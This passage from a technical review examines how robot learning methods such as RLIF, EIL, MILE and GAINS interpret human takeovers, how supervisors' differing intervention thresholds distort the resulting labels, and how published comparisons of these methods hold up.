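| Stagnation | Several steps together achieved too little, though each may look acceptable alone. | The robot made too little headway across the room, so steps 1 to 4 share the blame. |
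| Wrong course | An earlier choice was wrong, and the later steps may have carried it out well. | If the robot was heading for the wrong door, the mistake was at step 1 or before. |
| Caution | The human expected trouble, which may or may not have been coming. | The takeover alone doesn't show that any of the four steps was bad. |
| Personal taste | The behaviour didn't suit this person, or they wanted to do the task themselves. | The robot may have done nothing wrong by the standard of the task. |

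A wrong course is the hardest cause to detect from the values in the first section, because they measure only the chance of crossing the room undamaged. A robot that drove smoothly to the wrong door would score perfectly at every step. The human's correction can help identify this cause. If the human guides an arm from the blue hole to the red one, the new destination suggests that the original choice of hole was the problem.

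Takeovers made to avert imminent harm are also hard to distinguish from cautious ones, because a successful takeover prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was necessary. Waymo could estimate that outcome because it had detailed sensor recordings and could run the same software again. A robot's log usually contains only what happened after the human took control.

One takeover can also have several causes. A driver who is late for work may tolerate the car's slow driving until it hesitates at a junction, and then take over partly because of the hesitation and partly because of the hurry. The car did hesitate, but a driver with more time might not have taken over.

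## What happens to the labels when supervisors have different thresholds?

When a learner trains on records from both a hurried driver and an unhurried one, the same behaviour can get two different labels. This can happen whenever several people share the supervision, and the harm depends mainly on who was watching when.

### Three supervisors watch the same drift

Suppose three people each supervise one run of the robot that drifts towards the wall. All three judge the value gap correctly and take over as soon as it exceeds their threshold, which is 0.05 for the strict supervisor, 0.20 for the middle one and 0.30 for the lenient one. The gap is 0.02 at step 2, then grows to 0.08, 0.25 and 0.35 over the next three steps. The strict supervisor therefore takes over at step 3, the middle one at step 4 and the lenient one at step 5.

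RLIF penalises the step before each takeover, which is step 2 in the strict supervisor's run, step 3 in the middle supervisor's and step 4 in the lenient supervisor's. If the learner pools the three runs, the robot's actions get these rewards:

| Step | Value gap | Times the robot carried out the action | Penalties | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | −1/3 |
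| 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The disagreement helps here because the pooled rewards rank all four actions correctly, whereas the lenient supervisor alone would have given steps 1 to 3 the same reward of 0.

The sizes of the rewards are less reliable. The action at step 4 did more than twelve times as much damage as the one at step 2, but its mean penalty is only three times as large.

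### The share of supervisors who object

Let F(g) be the share of supervisors whose threshold lies below *g*. If all of them judge an action with a value gap of *g*, then

share of supervisors who take over = F(g)

In the example, F(0.08) is 1/3, F(0.25) is 2/3 and F(0.35) is 1. F can't fall as the gap grows, so a worse action never gets a better label. But actions with gaps of 0.06 and 0.19 get the same label, because one supervisor in three objects to each. Actions with gaps of 0.19 and 0.21 get different labels, because the middle supervisor's threshold lies between them. The pooled label therefore estimates the share of supervisors who object to an action, which is only loosely related to how much damage the action does.

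RLIF's rewards in the table differ from F in two ways. They are one step early, so the reward for step 2 reflects the gap at step 3. They also count only the supervisors who have not yet taken over. Two of the three would object to the gap at step 4, but the strict supervisor has already taken over by then, so the log contains one takeover in the two remaining runs.

A learner could correct for this by multiplying the shares of supervisors who let each step pass. In the example, (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3, so a third of the supervisors would tolerate the gap at step 4 and two thirds would not. The correction works as long as the gap keeps growing and the supervisors' thresholds don't change.

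Without it, the label depends on how the trouble developed. If the robot went straight from a good position to an action with a gap of 0.25, all three supervisors would still be watching and two of them would take over. After a slow drift, the strictest supervisor would already have taken over, and only one of the remaining two would do so at 0.25. Lenient supervisors also supply most of the data about very bad states, because strict supervisors rarely let the robot reach those states.

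### When each supervisor watches a different site

Suppose the strict supervisor watches the robot in one building and the lenient supervisor watches it in another. The action at step 2 gets −1 in the strict supervisor's building, while the action at step 3 gets 0 in the lenient supervisor's building although its gap is four times as large, so the labels reverse the order of the two actions.

In general, the pooled label for an action is

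the sum over supervisors of (share of the action's recorded uses that this person judged) × (1 if their threshold is below the gap, otherwise 0)

The labels are sure to put two actions in the right order, or tie them, only if each supervisor judged the same share of both. Randomly assigning supervisors to runs makes this roughly true at the start of a run, but less so later, once the strict supervisors have taken over.

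A reversal between two buildings may do little harm, because a policy chooses among the actions available in one state. It matters more if the robot's sensors can't distinguish the buildings, since the critic then merges the labels. It also matters if the robot can choose where to go, because a robot that still drives imperfectly would receive fewer penalties in the lenient supervisor's building and would learn to go there.

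The same reversal can happen within a single state if the agent changes between shifts. Suppose that in the first week the robot usually chooses an action with a gap of 0.08, and the strict supervisor takes over each time. In the second week, after an update, the robot chooses an action with a gap of 0.25, and the lenient supervisor doesn't intervene. The learner would treat the new action as better, and so would anyone who counted takeovers. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate an improvement if failures increase.

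### Effects on approvals, preferences and estimated gaps

EIL copes worse with pooled labels than RLIF does. With a window of two steps before each takeover, its labels for the three runs are:

| Step | Strict supervisor | Middle supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | good enough | good enough |
| 2 | bad | bad | good enough |
| 3 | intervention | bad | bad |
| 4 | – | intervention | bad |
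| 5 | – | – | intervention |

The strict supervisor takes over so early that the window covers step 1, where the robot chose the best available action. Steps 1 and 2 now each have conflicting labels. If the learner scores each action separately, the hinge losses again pull both scores to the limit B. Step 1 then ties with step 2, which was slightly harmful, even though most supervisors approved of step 1 and most objected to step 2. A loss that averages the labels, such as squared error, would preserve this difference.

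Preference pairs are more robust to differences in threshold. The three takeovers produce pairs with gaps of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.35, and the human's action is better in all of them. A supervisor with a threshold above zero, however strict, produces a correct pair whenever they judge the gap correctly. However, a method such as PVP gives all three pairs the same targets of +1 and −1, which exaggerates the importance of the small gap that led the strict supervisor to take over.

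Strict supervisors also produce more mislabelled pairs when their judgement is imperfect. Suppose supervisors misjudge value gaps with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot's action is really 0.05 better than the human's. The strict supervisor would take over in about 16% of these cases and the lenient supervisor in about 0.02%. Strict supervisors also supply more of the pairs because they take over more often, so the agent learns more of their habits.

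This may partly explain why so many corrections in the logs of Teegavarapu and colleagues were no better than the robot's action, although they don't break that result down by how readily each person stepped in. Corrections were less efficient than ordinary demonstrations for all eight participants.

MILE models the chance of a takeover with a probit formula that has a single effort constant, *c*, for everyone. Suppose the three supervisors' thresholds are their values of *c*, each person's judgement varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner uses the average threshold of 0.18 for everyone. It would overestimate every gap by 0.13 from the strict supervisor's takeovers and underestimate every gap by 0.12 from the lenient supervisor's. An action with a gap of 0.08 in the strict supervisor's building would appear to have a gap of 0.21, and one with a gap of 0.25 in the lenient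 supervisor's building would appear to have a gap of 0.13.

If all three supervisors oversee both actions equally often, the gaps stay in the same order but the difference between them shrinks. The learner would estimate the gaps at about 0.12 and 0.22.

### Disagreement between people or within one person

Pooled takeovers don't show whether several people disagree or one person is inconsistent. Suppose thresholds across people follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and each person's own judgement varies with standard deviation σ. The pooled chance of a takeover is then

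Φ((value gap − m) / √(σ² + τ²))

A single supervisor with a threshold of *m* and noisier judgement would produce the same curve. If σ and τ are both 0.1, the group's curve matches that of one supervisor whose judgement noise has a standard deviation of 0.14.

If supervisors differ from one another, the learner can estimate a threshold for each of them. But knowing who was on duty doesn't help when the same supervisor steps in early on Monday and late on Tuesday. To separate these two kinds of variation, researchers need the same people to judge the same behaviour several times.

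*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of the times differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

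The repeat viewings are good evidence of variation within one person, because the robot's behaviour and the operator were the same each time. A video also keeps playing after the operator marks it, so a strict operator sees the whole failure, unlike a strict supervisor who takes over. The operators could presumably remember some of the videos, but that should have made them more consistent, if anything.

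The percentages show that people can differ in consistency as well as strictness. They are weaker evidence of different thresholds, because they don't show how far apart the two operators' usual times were. Every video showed a failure, so the study didn't measure how often the operators would interrupt a successful run.

Variation of this size can easily move a label to the wrong action. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a difference of 20 to 50 frames is about 7 to 17 steps, so RLIF's penalty would start that many steps earlier or later on another viewing. The failure detector by Sa and colleagues leaves 3.5 seconds of each run unlabeled, which is long enough to cover most of these differences.

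### What happened when researchers varied the threshold

Spencer and colleagues varied a simulated driver's cost limit B_E from −1 (very strict) to 1 (very lenient) and trained EIL with one driver at a time. After 200 time steps, an intermediate limit best combined low error with little work for the supervisor. The strictest driver took control so often that the learner made few mistakes and saw too little variety. The most lenient driver hardly ever stepped in, so the learner got neither corrections nor useful labels.

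The threshold therefore affects both how the learner labels states and which states enter the data. The second effect is separate from the mislabelling in the wall example and would remain even if every label were correct.

In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, by contrast, RLIF performed worse as the threshold rose and supervisors became more lenient. The results are probably compatible. Spencer and colleagues measured what the learner could achieve with few steps and little help, while Pronovost and colleagues were mainly interested in how closely the stops define the task. A strict supervisor defines it more closely but takes more human effort. Neither group tested a mix of strict and lenient supervisors, but a mix might even do better than supervisors who share one threshold, because the strict ones would mark small errors and the lenient ones would let the agent reach more varied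 states.

Spencer and colleagues' car-racing test, in which both EIL and HG-DAgger reached a performance ceiling, comes closer to one. The supervisor scored similar-looking scenes inconsistently, so it was in effect strict in some places and lenient in others, like the two supervisors in separate buildings. Spencer and colleagues also found that the final policy depended heavily on the learner's starting point, and suggest a novice human might have a similar effect.

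The learner was capable of copying its supervisor because it used the features that the supervisor's own neural network had computed and had to learn only the 27 numbers in the last layer. But two details make it hard to attribute the ceiling to inconsistent labels. HG-DAgger hit the same ceiling, although it doesn't train on the agent's steps and so can't learn from false approvals. The test also included no consistent supervisor for comparison, so the supervisor's poor driving may have been responsible. Spencer and colleagues attribute the ceiling to "inconsistency or suboptimality".

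### Evidence from real supervisors

Real supervisors seem to differ in how much they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each taught a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack. In the first round of 25 runs, one operator was in control 34.6% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 16.4% for the other two. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%.

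The high share doesn't necessarily mean a low threshold. The operator may have stepped in more often or kept control for longer each time. After the first round, the robots also differed, because each had learned from its own operator's corrections. The researchers kept the three training histories separate, so the study doesn't show what pooling them would have done.

Nobody appears to have tested the distortion directly with people. A direct test would have supervisors with measurably different thresholds watch the same agent, then train one learner on their combined record and a separate learner on each person's record. The reversals in the wall example are therefore predictions of the threshold models, and their size in practice is unknown.

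### A threshold for each supervisor

The most direct remedy is to replace the single threshold in the probit formula with one for each person *i*:

chance of a takeover = Φ((value gap − c_i) / σ_i)

Varotto, Farah and colleagues tried something similar with drivers in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations* (2018). They studied 23 people who drove 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at peak hours with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. They analysed 23,568 one-second observations with a model that gives every driver two thresholds.

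In the model, drivers monitor how risky and difficult the situation feels. When that feeling rises above the upper threshold, they switch the system off or lower its target speed. When it falls below the lower threshold, they press the accelerator or raise the target speed. Between the two, they leave the system alone. A takeover can therefore mean that the car was too cautious, and a model with a single limit on badness would misclassify such takeovers.

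The differences in threshold between drivers were statistically significant. People who scored high on a "patient and careful" driving style had a narrower acceptable range. Drivers with a wider range were less likely to take over and made smaller changes to the target speed, so the size of a correction may also help estimate a person's threshold.

The thresholds also changed with the time since the driver had switched the system on, so a driver doesn't have one fixed limit. *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations* (2018), a longer article by the same researchers, describes thresholds that vary between drivers and within each driver over time.

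Varotto and colleagues showed that researchers can estimate personal thresholds from real takeovers, at least for a simple system. They did not use the estimates to train anything, and they note that their drivers were not representative of the driving population.

A robot learner also doesn't know the value gaps, and it can't determine them from takeover flags alone. Doubling every gap, threshold and standard deviation leaves the predicted takeovers unchanged, and so does adding 0.1 to every gap and threshold.

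The flags reveal supervisors' relative strictness if several supervisors judge the same action and are equally consistent. At a gap of 0.08, with σ = 0.1, the strict supervisor takes over 62% of the time and the lenient one 1.4%. We can infer from these rates that their thresholds are 2.5 standard deviations apart, even without knowing the gap.

If the learner knew the gaps and σ, twenty independent judgements at a gap of 0.08 would be enough to estimate the strict supervisor's threshold with a standard error of about 0.03. For the lenient supervisor, the same twenty would most likely include no takeovers, and the learner would learn only that the threshold is higher. However, successive steps of one run are not independent judgements, because a person who has decided to wait will usually keep waiting.

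### Do the corrections fix the scale?

Korkmaz and Bıyık's assumption about how people choose actions lets MILE measure the value gaps between actions from the corrections. If someone steers left in 73% of corrections in a given state and right in 27%, the value gap between the two is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The learner could then express that person's threshold in the same units.

But the scale depends on the supervisor. Suppose a second supervisor values the two actions exactly as the first does, but steers more consistently and goes left 88% of the time. The same formula gives a gap of about 2. If both supervisors step in at the same true gap, the more consistent one would appear to have a threshold twice as high. The corrections therefore set a scale for each supervisor, but these scales are comparable only if everyone chooses actions with the same consistency.

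Continuous movements add another difficulty, because their log-probabilities can be very large and depend on how certain the policy is. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore set *c* and σ to 3 and 1 for a lunar lander, and to 150 and 200 for a simulated arm that presses a button. The 50-fold difference in *c* doesn't measure a difference in people's reluctance to help. In the simulations, the researchers tuned *c* to keep interventions below 30%.

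In the MILE study with a real robot, ten participants intervened at a rate of about 30–40%. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicts no intervention and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. A shared threshold can therefore be useful, but the study did not test pooling, since MILE was trained on each participant's own data. The learned policy and mental model may also have absorbed some of the differences between people.

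Putting supervisors' labels on a common scale requires a reference they all share. A trained reference policy, such as the one Teegavarapu and colleagues used in simulation, would provide value gaps that don't depend on who took over. When no such policy exists, every supervisor could mark the same recorded runs before starting work, as the two operators did for Zhang and colleagues. Having each supervisor view each recording five times would show how early they tend to step in and how much their timing varies.

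### When a model treats strictness as error

In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method for combining labels from people of unequal reliability. It estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together. It can start by taking the majority's label for each item as correct and counting how often each person wrongly says "bad" or "fine". It then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to reliable people, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

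This is close to applying Bayes' rule separately to each supervisor, so a takeover by a nervous person would count for less than one by a calm person. But the method assumes that every action has one true label. People with different thresholds may all judge the action accurately but still disagree about what is acceptable.

Suppose the three supervisors watch a recording of the drifting robot in which nobody takes over. The strict supervisor objects to steps 3, 4 and 5, the middle supervisor to steps 4 and 5, and the lenient supervisor only to step 5. Dawid and Skene's method, started from the majority's labels, converges immediately and labels steps 4 and 5 as bad. By those labels, the middle supervisor is always right, the strict supervisor raised a false alarm at step 3, and the lenient supervisor missed a bad action at step 4. The method treats the middle supervisor's threshold as the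 truth only because it lies between the other two.

Similar methods exist for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) presents a way to estimate each trainer's reliability while the agent learns, and notes that the estimates also help the people who manage the trainers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines such estimates with requests for feedback on the actions the agent is least sure about. The trainers answer "right" or "wrong", and each one has a consistency level C, the probability that their answer is correct.

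In the formula they build on, one answer from a trainer multiplies or divides an action's weight by

C / (1 − C)

A single C doesn't suit supervisors with different thresholds. In the recording of the drifting robot, if the middle supervisor is right, the strict and lenient supervisors each make one mistake in five, so both have C = 0.8. Every answer from either of them would then change the weight by a factor of 4, even though the lenient supervisor's objections and the strict supervisor's approvals are always correct. A model with separate rates for false alarms and misses, like Dawid and Skene's, can use this information.

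Erskine and colleagues tested their method only with simulated trainers, in three games and a blood-glucose control task. Takeover records also differ from the feedback the method is designed for, because a trainer who answers "right" has judged the action, while a supervisor who doesn't take over may not have been looking.

Annotator models learn how people differ from cases that several people have judged, but usually only one person supervises a robot at a time. A takeover at step 3 also means that nobody sees what the robot would have done at steps 4 and 5. If a strict supervisor always works in one building and a lenient one in another, an annotator model cannot determine whether extra takeovers in the first building come from a stricter supervisor or a more dangerous floor. Rotating supervisors between sites would help, as would having several supervisors judge the same recordings.

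### Common instructions and recorded reasons

It may be easier to align supervisors' thresholds before collecting the data. A rule based on something measurable, like the estimated time to collision that Spencer and colleagues' driver used, would give supervisors a common standard. But their experiment had only one supervisor, so it doesn't show how well people would agree on it. They left differences between experts for future work.

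Instructions also limit what we can learn from a takeover. If the rule mentions only time to collision, a supervisor who follows it won't intervene when the robot stands still or heads for the wrong door. Instructions probably can't remove the kind of variation Zhang and colleagues found, because their operators disagreed with their own judgments as well as each other's.

*Physical AI* recommends that logs preserve the state that triggered an intervention and identify the purpose of the correction, because pulling a robot away from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish a task. A learner could use this information to avoid pooling takeovers that have different causes. But it would still need to know each supervisor's threshold, because two people can both select "too close to the wall" at very different distances from the wall. The learner can't estimate these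 personal thresholds unless the log also identifies the supervisor.

Another approach is to take the decision away from the supervisors. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) uses an allocation rule to choose which robots in a large fleet get help from a small group of people, and it assumes that all the people would act in the same way. Personal thresholds then don't affect when help arrives, but the learner loses the evidence that a takeover provides, because the timing no longer reflects a person's assessment of the robot.

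### GAINS: planning for an unpredictable supervisor

A learner can also tolerate inconsistent takeovers without explaining them. RIFT relied on its prior policy when simulated stops came late or at random. GAINS, which Zhang and colleagues developed after their timing study, changes the critic instead.

The robot gets a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. In simulation, it also gets −1 for a safety violation, such as leaving its workspace. GAINS has a *distributional critic*, which estimates the range of possible returns for each action instead of the average. Its two networks each output 25 estimates, from the worst likely return to the best. GAINS discards the highest few estimates when it calculates training targets, because critics tend to overestimate returns.

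To choose a movement, GAINS samples several candidates from the policy and averages the lowest 50% or 70% of each one's range, depending on the task. It carries out the candidate with the highest average, so it avoids actions that sometimes turn out badly even if they usually go well.

The pooled penalties from the wall example show what this does when thresholds differ. Treat steps 2, 3 and 4 as three candidate actions that draw a penalty of −1 in a third, a half and all of their uses, and ignore the reward for success:

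| Action | Average of all returns | Average of the lowest 70% | Average of the lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From step 2 | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| From step 3 | −0.50 | −0.71 | −1 |
| From step 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A more cautious choice gives more weight to the strictest supervisors. With the lowest 50%, an action that half the supervisors would tolerate looks as bad as one that none would tolerate. With the lowest third, the action from step 2 would also look that bad. The robot behaves as if a strict supervisor might be on duty, which is safe but makes it harder to distinguish small faults from large ones.

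Too much caution also slowed learning in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On a cube-lifting task, the success rate after 4,000 training steps was 10% lower when the robot considered only the lowest 10% of returns than when it considered the lowest 70%. With the lowest 90%, the robot was not cautious enough and learned less efficiently.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on a task where a robot pushed boxes to targets. Without the cautious choice, the success rate fell by 13.4% and the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations during training. Replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one also clearly lowered success. The largest reported drop, 30.7%, came from removing a change to the critic's loss that gives large success rewards more influence. That change deals with rare rewards, so some of GAINS's good results come from something other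 than its handling of inconsistent supervisors.

These tests are fairly realistic in one respect, because people decided when to intervene even in the simulations, where a trained policy supplied the corrections. But Zhang and colleagues did not vary the supervisors' thresholds, and GAINS receives no information about who was supervising. A wide range of returns could come from a strict supervisor, a slippery object or the robot's own unpredictable movements, and the critic would represent all three the same way. The policy also still trains on the average of the estimated returns, so if one building has a strict supervisor and another a lenient one, the reversed labels can still affect what it learns.

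## Do the readings lead to different results in the same test?

Several research groups have compared methods that interpret takeovers differently by running them on the same tasks. In each comparison, the group's own new method did best overall. How the older methods ranked against each other is often more informative, because the researchers had less reason to tune any of them to do well.

### Copying some of the robot's own steps

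HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did, but other imitation methods keep some of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced intervention weighted regression (IWR), which copies both the human's and the robot's steps and gives each group half the total weight. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sirius, which also gives half the weight to corrections but ignores the 15 robot steps (about two seconds) before each takeover.

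The table shows how each method would weight the run in which the robot drifted towards the wall, if that run were the only data and Sirius ignored two steps instead of 15.

| Step | In control | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | robot | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | robot | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 4 | robot | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 5 | human | 100% | 50% | 50% |

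IWR copies even the harmful action at step 4, because it doesn't treat the takeover as a criticism of the steps before it. Mandlekar and colleagues assume that people take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise series of movements will work, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder. Training on the robot's own steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it doesn't start making entirely different mistakes. Sirius leaves out step 4 on the assumption that the human thought the robot was about to fail. EIL's reading is similar, but EIL also trains the robot to avoid the bad steps.

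In simulation, one operator taught an arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three operators each taught it to load a coffee machine. IWR reached 87.3% success on threading and 87.5% on coffee, while HG-DAgger reached 75.3% and 69.6%. Mandlekar and colleagues then trained IWR on the data that operators had collected with HG-DAgger, and it still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee, so its advantage came mainly from how it used the log. The equal weighting also mattered, because a version that pooled all the steps without it reached only 74.7% on threading.

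Sirius did consistently better than IWR on two simulated and two real-robot tasks, though with a single operator for each task. The two methods also weight demonstrations differently. In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues changed only how Sirius treated the 15 steps before a takeover. When Sirius copied them like any other robot steps, its success rate fell on both simulated tasks, which is good evidence that those steps are worse than average.

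Penalising those steps isn't necessarily better than ignoring them. Liu and colleagues trained IQL, a reinforcement learning method, on the same data, with a reward of −0.25 for each step in the window, 0.25 for each human step and 1 for success. IQL did much worse than Sirius. The data may have been unsuitable for IQL, because the human rescued every run that got into trouble. The data therefore contained no failures, which made it hard for the critic to learn which actions were bad.

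### MILE with 15 episodes of data

Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. They also included a neural network that predicted interventions without MILE's model of the supervisor. All methods started from the same mediocre policy, with no expert demonstrations. MILE trained once on 15 episodes (five for the lander), and the other methods collected data until they had the same number of interventions.

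MILE did best on the drawer and button tasks. It tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lander and with RLIF on the peg. The readings are hard to rank from this test alone because different methods matched MILE on different tasks.

Korkmaz and Bıyık then ran the drawer and peg tasks for 20 rounds of one episode each. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the expert that supplied the corrections, and later exceeded it. The other methods mostly fell short of the expert. In a further test on the drawer task, Korkmaz and Bıyık also gave the other methods expert demonstrations. The imitation methods became competitive with MILE but levelled off at about the expert's success rate. RLIF remained behind MILE even with five demonstrations.

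On a real arm, a person supervised the robot as it tried to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The starting policy had learned from 120 demonstrations but could not complete the task. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 supervised runs, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık left out RLIF because it had done worse than the imitation methods in simulation, so there is no comparison between MILE and a takeover penalty with a real person supervising.

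The study with ten participants can't provide a comparison between methods either, because none of them trained a robot with a rival method. Most rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

### GAINS against RLIF and four other methods

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS, which penalises takeovers and chooses its actions cautiously, on four simulated tasks. People decided when to take over, and trained policies supplied the corrections. The other methods included RLIF, Sirius, HIL-SERL and AWAC. HIL-SERL learns from task success and does not penalise takeovers. AWAC copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those its critic rates highly.

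GAINS was clearly best at pushing boxes to targets and straightening a rope. On the box task it reached 94% success, beating RLIF by 44%, AWAC by 63%, HIL-SERL by 67% and Sirius by 75%. If these are percentage points, RLIF succeeded about half the time and Sirius about a fifth. On the easier tasks of picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, AWAC did about as well as GAINS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AWAC benefited from reliable corrections, which are safe to copy.

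The comparison between RLIF and HIL-SERL is the most useful one here for deciding how to read a takeover. Comparing GAINS with RLIF helps little, since both penalise the step before the takeover. All the methods shared the same basic architecture, and Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the success reward that it normally lacks. This makes RLIF close to HIL-SERL with a takeover penalty, and it did 23% better than HIL-SERL on the box task. This supports adding the penalty to a task reward.

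Without the success reward, RLIF did about as well for the first 3,000 steps of the cabinet task and then deteriorated rapidly. Zhang and colleagues explain that it had learned mainly to avoid interventions. The lander that RLIF trained in the RIFT experiments failed in much the same way, but the supervisors there were simulated and supplied no corrections. In the cabinet task, people chose when to intervene and the corrections were good, yet the problem still occurred.

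Sirius probably did poorly because it assumes that a robot usually behaves reasonably when nobody intervenes. That made sense in its own tests, where the robot had already learned from demonstrations. The simulated tasks in the GAINS study provided no demonstrations, so Sirius may have copied a lot of aimless movement. Zhang and colleagues also updated it continuously instead of in separate rounds.

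The simulation setup may have favoured GAINS on the box and rope tasks, the two on which it had a clear lead. The policies that supplied the corrections on these tasks had been trained with GAINS, using more detailed rewards, because another algorithm learned too slowly. Every method received corrections from the same policies, but those corrections may have been easier for GAINS to learn from.

The real-robot tests avoid this problem because people supplied the corrections as well as the timing. GAINS picked up a spoon and inserted a USB plug with over 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes of training. RLIF did poorly with the plug, possibly because the operator's view was blocked and the takeovers came late. AWAC started well, with the help of 20 demonstrations, but became unstable on the spoon task.

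### Q-OIL with four real supervisors

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared a wide range of readings in simulation. They tested Q-OIL, which gives a bonus for human-controlled steps, against methods including HG-DAgger, Sirius, RLIF and PVP, which learns from implied preferences. Over 100,000 steps on three robot-arm tasks, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and learned fastest. The supervisor was the researchers' own progress-based model.

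In the test with four real supervisors, each method had only 8,000 steps to learn to lift an object and 12,000 to learn to move a can. Q-OIL again did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something useful on both tasks, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within those limits.

This test is fairer to the other methods because real people don't follow any method's model. But the budget was much too small for two of the methods, which may also have biased the comparison. On a real robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the other methods extra steps on one task so that they would have some successes to compare.

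### Each method met the supervisor it assumes

RLIF's simulated tests mostly used supervisors who react to a value gap. MILE's used supervisors who follow its own probit formula, and Q-OIL's used supervisors who react to slow progress. Each method therefore had an advantage over rivals that make different assumptions about supervisors.

The advantage is easiest to see for MILE. With its settings for the drawer task (*c* = 60 and σ = 75), the simulated supervisor takes over about 21% of the time even when the value gap is zero, compared with 5% for RLIF's simulated supervisor. MILE apparently uses the same constants as the supervisor, so it accounts for the extra takeovers and treats them as weak evidence, whereas RLIF gives the robot a full penalty for each one. Needless penalties that fall equally on all good actions would do little harm over a very long training run, but in 15 episodes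 they could easily obscure the useful penalties.

MILE's simulated supervisor also predicted the robot's behaviour from 100 recorded runs of the starting policy, so its predictions were probably accurate at first. Nobody appears to have tested MILE with RLIF's value-gap supervisor, or with one whose predictions are badly wrong.

The amount of data is a separate problem for RLIF. An episode in MILE's tests lasted at most 1,000 steps, so 15 episodes contained at most 15,000. RLIF had to train a critic on this data before it could improve the policy much, whereas HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius only had to copy actions. RLIF can sometimes work with little data, since it learned to insert a peg on a real robot in about 20 minutes. But the small amount of data could also explain its failures in these comparisons, so they don't show that its reading of takeovers is wrong.

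### Ranking six methods under different supervisors

A simulated supervisor doesn't have to match people in every detail to be useful for choosing between methods. It has to put the methods in the right order. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with the six methods from their study with real people:

- Q-OIL
- Q-OIL without the loss that copies the human's actions
- Q-OIL without its bonus
- HG-DAgger
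- HIL-SERL
- RLIF

They ranked the methods by final success rate with the four people, then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors. One intervened when progress was slow, another when the robot's actions were poor, and the third at random, about as often as people did. All three corrected the robot using a partly trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time. They kept control for lengths of time sampled from real interventions, excluding the longest quarter.

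The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks, the correlation for six methods is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 35

The correlation between two rankings is 1 when their orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The progress-based supervisor had a correlation of 1.0 with the real ranking, and the other two had lower ones. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers and worse when the supervisor reacted to poor actions. The supervisor that reacted to poor actions also gave HG-DAgger an advantage. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same methods just by changing the simulated supervisor.

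The perfect score is unlikely to be pure luck, because a random ordering of six methods would have only a 1 in 720 chance of being right. It is much weaker evidence that the progress-based model is better than the alternatives. Swapping one pair of neighbouring methods lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs lowers it to 0.89, so a few close results can decide which supervisor looks best.

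Some of the results may well have been close. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn with real people, so which of them ranked higher may depend on very small differences. Three of the six methods are versions of Q-OIL, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

The real ranking is also uncertain because the 48 runs include only eight per method across the two tasks. If two methods' true success rates differ by 5 percentage points and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse method would still come out ahead in about 16% of comparisons. The ranking also doesn't show the size of the differences, so a simulated supervisor could predict the order perfectly and still greatly exaggerate one method's lead.

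The test is a good reason to include a progress-based supervisor in future simulations. Showing that this supervisor could replace human ones would require tests with more methods, tasks and people.

### Which differences hold up

RLIF and HG-DAgger appear together in three of these studies, and their order changes:

| Study | Who decided when to take over | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated supervisor, value gap | RLIF on all three tasks |
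| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Simulated supervisor, probit formula | RLIF on the peg task, HG-DAgger on the lander |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Four people | HG-DAgger |

The supervisor, the tasks and the amount of data all changed between the studies, so the table doesn't show which change caused the reversal. The small amount of data is a likely cause, because HIL-SERL also failed in the study with four people, even though it doesn't penalise takeovers.

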